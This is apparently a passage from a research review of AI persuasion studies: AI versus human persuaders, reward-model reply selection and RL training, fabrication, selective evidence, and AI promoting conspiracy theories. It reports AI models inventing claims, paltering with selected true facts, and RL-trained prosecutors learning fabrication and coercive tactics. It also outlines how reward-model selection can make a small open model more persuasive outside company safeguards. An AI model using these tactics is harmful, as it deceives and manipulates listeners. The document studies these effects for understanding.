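
People can tell a researcher that they now support a policy without giving anything up. Earlier work by members of the same group found that AI's effects on opinions could be unrelated to its effects on behaviour, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. The fourth experiment therefore asked people to give away money.

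The human persuaders were 18 canvassers raising money for Save the Children. They came from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose team had already raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

In the first version of the paper, published in June 2026, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 17 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 6 pence. In the revised version, from November, the AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers'. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

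Participants then rated their partner on seven techniques that might encourage giving, such as stirring emotions or helping the person plan how to donate. They rated the AI higher on all seven, though its prompt had asked for only one. The AI may have used the other six without being told to, or people who liked the conversation may have given their partner high marks for everything.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the donation result overstates what AI can do, because the canvassers were competing for fractions of a pound. The firm's record supports this objection. Its 22,583 donors had given an average of about £36.50 each, whereas the participants were deciding what to do with £1 that the researchers had just given them. The experiment shows that AI's advantage extends to a real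 choice about a small sum. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves say that the result might be different for votes or larger donations.

### Effects after five to ten months

By the follow-up survey in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

People may not have forgotten the human arguments any faster than the AI's. If the canvassers had kept 15% of their 6.9-point effect, as the AI did, about one point would have remained, which is hard to detect in a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues say only that the AI retained at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did.

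Even that was somewhat surprising. Psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if the AI had succeeded by giving listeners too little time to think, its effect might have worn off faster than the humans'. The researchers saw no sign of this, though they had not registered a plan for the follow-up in advance.

The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations about four and a half months after the conversation, when participants received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children.

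The effect of a single conversation is therefore mostly gone after several months. A campaign that talks to voters the day before an election would not need a lasting effect, and a chatbot that people use every week could repeat its arguments. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, the AI became less persuasive with repetition, apparently because people learned that its advice was unreliable. But quiz questions have right answers, and a voter who hears one-sided arguments about the minimum wage may never get such a clear sign that the AI is unreliable.

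### Text, strangers and paid volunteers

All of these contests took place in text, which suits a system that can write a detailed paragraph in seconds. People may do better when they can use their voice, their face or their standing in a community. The canvassers in particular may have lost some of their usual advantages by typing. Existing evidence suggests the difference could be modest. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and another experiment in which attentive, non-judgmental listening over video added nothing. Neither tested AI against a skilled person in the same room.

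The chat software may also have slowed the humans down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent them from using AI-written text, and they could not start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker who texts voters can prepare answers to common objections and paste them in. Much of the AI's lead seems to come from throughput, so having a few dozen well-researched paragraphs ready might narrow it considerably.

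The persuaders and their listeners were strangers. Much persuasion happens between people who know each other, such as friends, relatives, or doctors and patients, and an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than someone the listener trusts. The experiments also did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

Finally, the listeners were volunteers who earned about £12 an hour. Tadepalli argues that such people are unusually easy to persuade, because they have agreed to pay attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Many took part several times, although the AI was also more persuasive than the humans in listeners' first sessions. Outside a paid study, an advocate would first have to get someone to agree to a 14-minute conversation about a topic such as the state pension age.

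## How prompts and training make a model more persuasive

Every AI in these contests was set up to persuade, and the setup affects the result. An operator can change a model's instructions, train it further, pay for a larger one or give it information about the listener. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared these options across 707 political issues. It is the published version, which appeared in *Science* in December 2025, of the British experiments described earlier. Post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Larger models and personal data had smaller effects.

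### Telling the model to use facts

Each conversation used one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, to point out that similar people agreed, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, a door-to-door technique called deep canvassing. One drew on the style of British parliamentary debates, and one described all the strategies and let the model choose. The last asked for plenty of facts and evidence.

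Models with the basic instruction moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. Instructing them to use facts raised this by about 2.3 points, to 10.6, while the next-best instruction raised it by 1.4. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, even though deep canvassing has a good record among human campaigners. Perhaps a typed chat of at most ten turns is too short for a method that starts with a lot of listening.

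The instruction to use facts also produced the most claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation under this instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with so few instructions, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99.

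It is not clear why more claims should help. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) suggest three possibilities. Each claim may add a little to the persuasive effect. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, in which case the quality of each argument would hardly matter.

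### Choosing each reply with a reward model

An instruction applies to the whole conversation. A reward model makes it possible to optimise each reply separately. The 2025 procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with each person's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a second copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be. This copy was the reward model.
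3. In new conversations, the advocate drafted several candidate replies at every turn. There were at least 12 in one experiment and 20 in another.
4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the software sent the listener only the one with the highest score.

Suppose a user says that a higher minimum wage would close her uncle's café. The model drafts one reply that cites a study of small restaurants, one that sympathises with the uncle, and one that asks how many people he employs. If the reward model predicts that these replies would leave her at 46, 44 and 41 respectively on the opinion scale, she sees the first because it scores highest, and she never learns that there were other drafts. The same selection happens each time she answers, so small advantages can accumulate over the conversation.

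This procedure trains only the reward model and leaves the advocate unchanged. The reward model can then work with any advocate whose drafts it can access, including a commercial model that outsiders cannot retrain.

Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points with two open-weight Llama models. The smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers set in training), went from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger and more expensive model. An operator with modest computing resources could therefore build a persuasive model without going through a large company and its safeguards, although collecting tens of thousands of rated conversations would still take money and time.

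Commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, which gave the reward model less variety to choose from. The reward model also chose only among drafts written under a single instruction, and mixing drafts from several instructions might have produced a larger gain.

The researchers also tried the simpler method of training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added only 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. One possible reason is that successes alone don't show what caused them, since some of those listeners may have been easy to persuade whatever the model wrote. The reward model, by contrast, also learned from failures.

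Imitation did help in a smaller experiment. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions. Training a small Llama model on persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage, which trained it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added almost nothing (0.03). But the model had already been trained on conspiracy websites, so it may have had more to learn from good arguments than a model that could already hold a sensible conversation. The second stage also used the same collection of arguments as the first, so it may have added little because the model had already learned most of what was useful in them.

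### Larger models and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of size by estimating the computing power used in each model's original training, which depends on its number of parameters and the amount of text it trained on. The largest estimate was more than ten thousand times the smallest. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 1.6 points more persuasion, so a doubling would add about half a point.

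The clearest evidence comes from open-weight models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way, where a tenfold increase in computing power moved opinions by a further 1.8 points. Among models that companies had post-trained by their own undisclosed methods, the estimated gain was 0.3 points, and the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 1.9. Grok-3 used roughly 12 times as much computing power as GPT-4o, according to outside estimates, but it moved opinions by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

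That version of GPT-4o also beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The two were probably the same size, so the gain most likely came from OpenAI's post-training. It was larger than the trend would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Nothing indicates that OpenAI was trying to make the model more persuasive. A routine update can evidently change how well a model argues, and a campaign using that model would get the improvement without doing anything.

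Personal data added less than any of these. In some conversations, the model received the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In others, the researchers used up to nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI, to train the model or the reward model. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. This may be because a model can learn a good deal from the conversation even without this information. For example, someone who says she objects to a wage rise because of her uncle's café has shown the model which argument to answer.

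Other studies disagree about personalisation. Dalmiere and colleagues had expected it to matter, because in an earlier experiment GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading people than a human without it. In their own study, personalised texts by GPT-4 persuaded readers no more than neutral texts did. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the findings conflict because some researchers personalise with a person's initial opinions and others with demographic details. The small effect in the 2025 experiments is the best-measured of these results, but it applies to a single conversation with a stranger, so it doesn't show what a chatbot could do with months of a user's messages.

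### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the models' claims were true. They used software to extract 466,769 claims and rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 100 by checking it against the web. The software's ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

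| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models trained to imitate successful conversations | +0.3 (could be zero) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts | +2.3 on average | −16 for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
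| Largest Llama model told to fabricate | −0.7 (could be zero) | −2.5 |

To estimate the largest effect these changes could have together, the researchers used software to predict which combinations of model, instruction, training and personalisation would be most persuasive. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setup. Among people who had disagreed at the start, they moved opinions by 26.5 points. The advocates made about 22 claims in each of these conversations, of which about 30%, or six to seven claims, were inaccurate. In the average setup, they made between five and six claims, of which 16%, or about one claim, were inaccurate.

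The inaccuracy could help persuade people, since an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one, or it could be a by-product of making so many claims. The AI Security Institute favours the second explanation. According to DIGIT, the institute suggested that a model told to give a lot of information may run out of reliable material and turn to weaker claims.

The fabrication experiment supports this. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts. However, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so listeners heard nearly the same mixture of true and false claims. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a real advantage for false claims.

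Other results support the by-product explanation. Among setups that made the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations made them almost five percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive. In the 2026 contest with human experts, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. If false claims helped only by adding to the total, an operator could replace them with true ones and lose little persuasiveness, provided enough true ones were available.

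Training directly for persuasion may be more dangerous. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in real cases from London's Old Bailey court. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many replies and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Each model received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to convince a juror, played by another AI. The score depended almost entirely on how much the juror's estimated probability of convicting rose.

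The larger prosecutor raised a sceptical juror's probability of guilt, which started at 10%, by 37 percentage points before training and 86 after it. Fabrications increased from about one per trial to more than six, although nobody had told the models to invent anything. Fabrication and some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were among those most closely associated with success, and the score did not favour the honest ones.

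The models also became worse at recognising fabricated claims when asked about them. Wei and colleagues then trained them to spot fabrications almost perfectly, but the models still used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before. Subtracting points for each such tactic cut their number by more than half, though the models then gained much less in persuasiveness.

These results fit the by-product explanation better than they first appear to, because a prosecutor with a short list of evidence can add claims only by repeating itself or making them up. But the juror was an AI, and the study doesn't show that people would have rewarded the same invented claims. Since listeners in the 2026 contest barely noticed inaccurate claims, training a model on people's reactions might not do much to keep it truthful either.

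### Newer models respond differently

Hackenburg and colleagues collected the data for their 2025 study between December 2024 and May 2025, using models such as Llama 3, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Companies have since replaced all of these with more capable models. The exact gains from the reward model, model size, personalisation and the instruction to use facts were all measured on the older models, as was the 30% rate of inaccuracy.

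Chen, Kalla and Le retested the instruction to use facts on newer models, in two experiments with 19,145 people in August and November 2025. Participants discussed either a $15 federal minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, while a placebo group mostly watched an unrelated video. The main measure was the share of people who agreed with the chatbot's position at the end, so the results are not directly comparable with points on an opinion scale. In August, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

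The November experiment found large differences between companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to its side, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. These averages are imprecise because the effects varied between issues and sides. On the minimum wage alone, Claude clearly beat Grok, by 16.7% to 10.7%. These models are no longer the newest, so the ranking may have changed.

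All four chatbots did better when arguing for the two policies, the more liberal side, than against them. Claude moved 26% of people toward the policies and 12% away from them. Each chatbot argued against its listener's initial view, so different people heard the two sides. Opponents of these policies may have been easier to move, so the result does not establish that the models were better at making liberal arguments.

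The researchers told half the chatbots to use facts, the instruction that had worked best in the earlier experiments. Averaged over all the models, it made no difference. In November, it raised Claude's effect from 17.4% to 20.3% and Grok's from 10.4% to 13.7%, but it cut GPT-5's from 20.4% to 11.0%. GPT-4.1 had also become less persuasive with it in August. With Gemini 3, the instruction reduced the share of people who changed sides but slightly increased the average movement on a five-point scale, a measure that also counts people who moved without crossing the middle.

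GPT-5 did follow the instruction. Software rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on ten persuasive strategies, and GPT-5's score for citing sources and numbers rose from 1.8 to 4.8. It also asked fewer questions about the listener's situation, showed less sympathy, admitted more uncertainty and made fewer suggestions for action, such as calling a representative or signing a petition. Across all the conversations, people changed their views more when the chatbot asked questions, sympathised or suggested action, and less when it admitted uncertainty. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable association with how much they changed their views.

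These associations could partly reflect reverse causation, because a chatbot may suggest signing a petition only once the listener has started to agree. The rating for sources and numbers also isn't a count of claims, so a reply with one well-sourced statistic could score higher than one with ten unsourced facts. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier finding about claim density, which also held for newer models in the 2026 contest.

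GPT-5.4 was told to use facts in that contest. If it responds to that instruction as GPT-5 did, a plainer instruction would have made it more persuasive and widened its lead over the debaters and canvassers.

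## How selected evidence misleads even when every claim is true

An operator could try to prevent false claims like those in the persuasion experiments by making its advocate check every statement. But the advocate would still choose which true facts to mention. Selected evidence, meaning facts chosen because they support one side, can lead a listener to a very different conclusion than the full evidence would.

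### Six true facts about the minimum wage

Suppose a voter has no idea whether a minimum wage rise would make low-paid workers better off, so she puts the odds at even. An advocate for the rise tells her six true facts. Each is 1.5 times likelier to exist if the rise helps workers than if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each fact (assuming the facts are independent of each other):

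1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 11.4

Odds of 11.4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 11.4 ÷ 12.4, or about 92%.

This calculation would be right if she had come across the six facts by chance. What she actually learned is that an advocate who was looking for facts on one side managed to produce six. She should therefore use a different ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing this case if the advocate's side is right ÷ chance of hearing it if that side is wrong)

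If the advocate could have found six such facts whichever side was right, both chances are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 50%.

Most advocates fall between these extremes. Suppose each relevant fact has a 60% chance of favouring the rise if the rise helps workers and a 40% chance if it doesn't, which gives the same ratio of 1.5. The advocate searches some number of facts and presents six favourable ones if it can find them.

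| Facts the advocate can search | Chance of finding six if its side is right | Chance of finding six if its side is wrong | What the voter should believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.7% | 0.4% | 92% |
| 10 | 63% | 17% | 79% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 87% | 53% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 99.4% | 50% |

If an advocate knows only six facts and all of them favour their side, those facts give a voter strong evidence. An advocate with thirty facts to choose from can nearly always find six that favour their side, so the voter learns almost nothing from hearing them. In general, the better an advocate is at finding support for either side, the less a voter can learn from a good case about which side is right. An AI that can draw on most of the published research on a question is much more like the second advocate.

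The voter rarely knows how many facts the advocate had to choose from, but this uncertainty doesn't help her much. If she starts out thinking six and thirty are equally likely, she should end at about 51%. An advocate with thirty facts is far more likely to find six favourable ones, so hearing six suggests that the advocate had thirty to choose from.

### The clever arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* describes a "clever arguer" at an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The arguer sells his services to whichever owner bids more. He writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that this owner's box holds the diamond, then fills the space above with signs in its favour, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds. Because he wrote the conclusion first, it depends on who paid him and not on what the boxes contain. A curious person would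 list the signs on both boxes before writing a conclusion, and that conclusion would be worth reading. A system prompt that assigns a model a side to argue fixes the conclusion in the same way.

A 2007 follow-up, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, restricts the arguer to true statements and illustrates the problem with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time. The listener doesn't know which side. A speaker flips the coin ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker picked those three flips before looking at them, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reported every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. The same true statement supports opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose what to report.

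When readers discussed how a listener's belief should change while the arguer is talking, Yudkowsky (2007) replied that it should go up with each point, since each one shows that the arguer had not yet run out, and then drop sharply when he stops. In the minimum wage example, suppose the voter knows there are twenty relevant facts and that the advocate will use every favourable one. If the advocate stops at six, the other fourteen must point the other way, and her belief in the rise should fall to about 4%. A chatbot rarely gives this signal, because it can keep answering until the user leaves.

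Yudkowsky also warned against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. If someone already knows the best arguments for her side, she has no reason to suppose there are more that she hasn't heard, so the opposing facts still count. Selected evidence is most dangerous for someone who is new to a subject and hears only one side.

### How a biased investigation persuades a rational judge

Knowing about an advocate's bias does not fully protect even a perfectly rational listener. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to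 report the full result.

Among 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. What happens to them depends on the investigation:

- **No investigation:** the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent.
- **A perfect investigation:** she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits the rest.
- **The prosecutor's best investigation:** it incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. That makes 30 guilty and 30 innocent people, so an incriminated defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty. The judge convicts all 60.

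The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and she reasons correctly. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average out to the original 30%, and they do, since she is at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in 40. But the investigation doesn't make her more accurate. If she had acquitted everybody, she would have been right in 70 of the 100 cases. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70.

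The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts once she is at least 50% sure of guilt. More certainty doesn't help him, so he designs an investigation that implicates as many innocent people as it can while still leaving her sure enough to convict. Voting has a similar threshold, since someone who is 51% sure that a policy is good may vote the same way as someone who is 99% sure. If the prosecutor's reward instead rose in direct proportion to the judge's belief in guilt, he could gain nothing on average, because her belief, averaged over the investigation's possible results, would stay the same.

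Unlike Yudkowsky's arguer, who hides facts after seeing them, this prosecutor hides nothing and gets all his influence from deciding which questions to ask. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the same reasoning to a lobby group that chooses which studies to fund to sway a politician. An AI advocate that had to report everything it found could still decide where to look. For example, it could look up how minimum wages affect total employment but never how they affect teenagers' hours.

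In *Bayesian persuasion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli doubts how far the model applies to real conversations, because it requires a list of every possible state of the world. For a question about Apple, the list might include how many iPhones the company sold and how much time people spend on their Macs. He expects such a list to be practically impossible to write in most cases. The 60% conviction rate therefore shows what selection can achieve in principle, but it can't be used to estimate how often selection works on voters.

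### When silence gives the advocate away

A sceptical listener can sometimes count an advocate's omissions against it. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that scepticism can force a speaker to reveal everything, provided the speaker can prove any true claim. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) recounts that Sanford Grossman reached the same result that year. Economists call this unravelling.

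Suppose an independent institute grades every campaign's wage plan from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. A campaign can publish or withhold its grade but cannot forge it.

1. If every campaign kept quiet, voters would assume the average grade of 3. Campaigns with a 4 or 5 therefore publish.
2. Voters now know that a silent campaign has a 1, 2 or 3, so they assume a 2. Campaigns with a 3 publish.
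3. Silence now means a 1 or 2, which averages 1.5, so campaigns with a 2 publish as well.
4. Only campaigns with a 1 remain silent, and voters know exactly what their silence means.

The process breaks down when a campaign might have no grade and cannot prove that it has none. Suppose the institute grades only half the plans, chosen at random. Many silent campaigns then have no grade to reveal, so voters should treat silence as a grade of about 2.6. A campaign with a 1 or 2 therefore does better by staying silent. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* traces this pattern through several models since 1985. Full disclosure fails when listeners don't know how much evidence the speaker has and the speaker cannot prove that it has no more.

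Someone discussing the minimum wage with a chatbot knows even less than these voters. She doesn't know which studies exist or which of them the chatbot has access to, so she can't draw any conclusion from what it leaves out. She also may not know that its answers favor one side.

People also tend to be too trusting when they do know that a sender can withhold information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, much as theory predicts. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders had left out, unless they got repeated feedback.

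Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied why this happens. Participants estimated the average of six numbers, which a computer had drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them more of the numbers, favouring those on the side they had guessed. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

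For example, someone who sees 130 and guesses "above" might then see 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers must be below 100, and each has an expected value of 70, so the best estimate is (130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110. A large share of participants gave answers like 130, as if they had ignored the missing numbers.

People seem to make this mistake mostly because they forget about the missing numbers. A reminder on the screen to think about them cut the error by about half. Making the arithmetic more complicated increased the error, even though the missing numbers were no harder to work out. A conversation with dozens of claims may have a similar effect, although Enke's participants were averaging numbers and had no political views at stake.

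A second advocate could supply what the first leaves out, but this doesn't always work. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that a sophisticated and well-informed listener may not need competing advocates, and that competition is not generally enough for other listeners.

### Language models in persuasion games

Researchers have begun to put language models into these games. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) sets up a courtroom in which one model plays a self-interested prosecutor and another plays the judge. Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, this one can see all the evidence and show the judge only some of it.

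Some models have been able to follow the logic of such games since at least early 2025. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models on 62 persuasion problems that theorists had already solved. Two of them, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, matched the theory closely enough for the researchers to use them in further experiments. Both were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

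*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tested how much a language model could increase a small Llama model's support for a claim, measured on a seven-point scale, across 475 cases from debate websites and similar sources. DeepSeek-R1 raised support by an average of 0.23 points with a single message and 1.27 points over three rounds. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 points with a single message and 0.62 over three rounds. Reinforcement learning increased the three-round gain of a very small Llama persuader from 0.21 to 0.38 points, and also made it more persuasive with listener models not used in its training.

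The choice of listener mattered more than most of these differences. When Cheng and You replaced the Llama listener with a Mistral model, a single message from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.48 points, more than six times its gain with Llama. Forty-five people reviewed transcripts and generally found the Llama listener's reactions reasonable, but that doesn't show they would have reacted the same way. The senders also wrote ordinary arguments, so the gains reflect both the evidence they chose and how they presented it. These experiments show that models can act as selective senders with some skill, but not how much selection alone would move a person.

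### Does truth keep an advantage?

The side that is right should usually have more and better facts to draw on, which might give it an advantage even when both sides select their evidence. Thomas Costello and his colleagues tested this with conspiracy theories, and found in 2024 that a short conversation with an AI could substantially and lastingly reduce people's belief in one. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports that later versions of the experiment showed facts and evidence were what mattered most.

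That paper covers cases where few facts are available. Days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, Americans with conspiratorial views about these events discussed them with an AI. In both cases, their belief fell by about seven points out of 100 compared with people who had talked to the AI about something else. The AI also reduced belief more than a list of the known facts did. In the Trump case, where almost nothing was known about the gunman, it relied less on evidence and more on urging caution, asking questions and recommending credible sources. An AI can therefore talk people out of a belief without many facts, so its success is weaker evidence that facts give truth an advantage.

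In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could promote conspiracy theories as well as debunk them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

| Model and instructions | Change in belief when arguing against (points) | Change in belief when arguing for (points) | False claims when arguing for |
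|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o told to use only true claims | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

Without the instruction to use true claims, GPT-4o moved people about as far towards the theories when it argued for them as away from them when it argued against them. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Rational listeners who knew how the AI chose its claims could not, on average, become more confident in false theories, so these participants must have taken too much at face value. Nobody had told them what instructions the AI had, so they had little chance to do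 otherwise. They also rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger, and its information as newer, when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one.

Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the last experiment, people also wrote a social media post about the theory and said whether they would publish it. Arguing against a theory reduced the proportion who would publish a post supporting it by 24 percentage points, while arguing for a theory raised that proportion by no more than nine points with any model. People seem to be more careful about what they publish than about what they privately believe, although none of these posts went online.

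Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims made the biggest difference. It cut the model's effect by roughly two-thirds when the model promoted theories, but left the effect about the same when the model argued against them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue its side, often because it started laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

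When the truth-constrained model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's, or between seven and eight points. It emphasised suggestive facts, left out context and placed true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies forms of deception by language models, calls it "pragmatic distortion" and distinguishes it from fabrication and omission.

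Selection alone may not account for all of those seven or eight points, because about 6% of the model's claims were still false. Even in the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate on average, the two versions of GPT-4o without the truth instruction raised belief by about 11 points. But the researchers did not assign accuracy at random, and those conversations could still contain a false claim that mattered. Nobody has yet compared an advocate whose every claim is true with one that also gives the other side's facts.

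Paltering may also be harder to undo than lying. After the first experiment, people learned in a second conversation that the AI had misled them, and saw its false claims rebutted one by one. Their belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. This method has less to correct when each claim is accurate and only the overall impression is wrong. Penalising false statements more heavily is not a simple remedy. *Truth and Deception* (2026), which presents an economic model with separate costs for lying and deceiving, finds that the two costs have opposite effects on communication.

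A model can refuse to mislead in this way. GPT-5.2's prompt allowed it to invent evidence for the theories, but it argued against them in most conversations, and belief in them fell by 14 points. To do this, a model has to recognise that its assigned position is false, which is easier when the position is that the moon landing was staged than when it concerns raising the minimum wage. On most policy questions, either side can cite plenty of real studies and accurate figures. Telling a model to use only true claims would therefore probably weaken its case for a political position much less than it weakened the case for conspiracy theories.

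## Why it is hard to answer a fast and knowledgeable advocate

A voter who suspects that a chatbot is giving her only one side of the minimum wage debate could check its claims and search for the facts it left out, but this would take a long time.

### Claims take longer to check than to make

In the 2026 contest with expert persuaders, the unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Assuming each claim takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take about 74 minutes, more than five times as long as the conversation. That assumption is probably optimistic, because two minutes might be enough to confirm that a study exists and that the chatbot quoted its main figure correctly, but not to find out whether a study of café closures compared the right cafés.

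Hackenburg and colleagues report that the AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second to produce, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Over six exchanges, the AI would write nearly 1,800 words in under six seconds. A person reading 240 words a minute would need more than seven minutes to read them, about half the conversation.

People make far fewer claims than an AI does. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they had been making about three. A listener could check that many in six minutes.

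She doesn't have to check everything the AI wrote, though. If six of the 37 claims are false and she picks seven at random to check, which takes her 14 minutes, she has about a 74% chance of picking at least one false claim. Even three random checks give her a 42% chance. A few checks can expose an advocate that is careless with facts, although seven would turn up only about one of the six false claims on average. The checks have to be random or well chosen, because listeners in the contest barely noticed which claims were inaccurate.

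Spot checks don't expose an advocate that makes only true claims but omits other relevant facts, because every claim checked turns out to be true. To find the omissions, a voter has to research the subject herself without knowing what she is looking for.

### Why a missing rebuttal proves little

After ten minutes, the voter may have no answer to the chatbot's case. The more likely she was to find a good answer if one existed, the more reason she has to conclude that there isn't one.

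Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that a good rebuttal does or does not exist. As a newcomer to the subject, she would think of an existing rebuttal one time in ten. She would therefore come up empty 90% of the time if there is a rebuttal, and 100% of the time if there isn't. The probability that one exists, given that she found nothing, is:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

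Her failure to find a rebuttal has lowered her estimate of the chance that one exists from 50% to 47%. A labour economist who also starts at 50%, but would find an existing rebuttal nine times in ten, should drop to about 9% after the same failure. The economist has learned much more from failing, though both may feel equally stumped.

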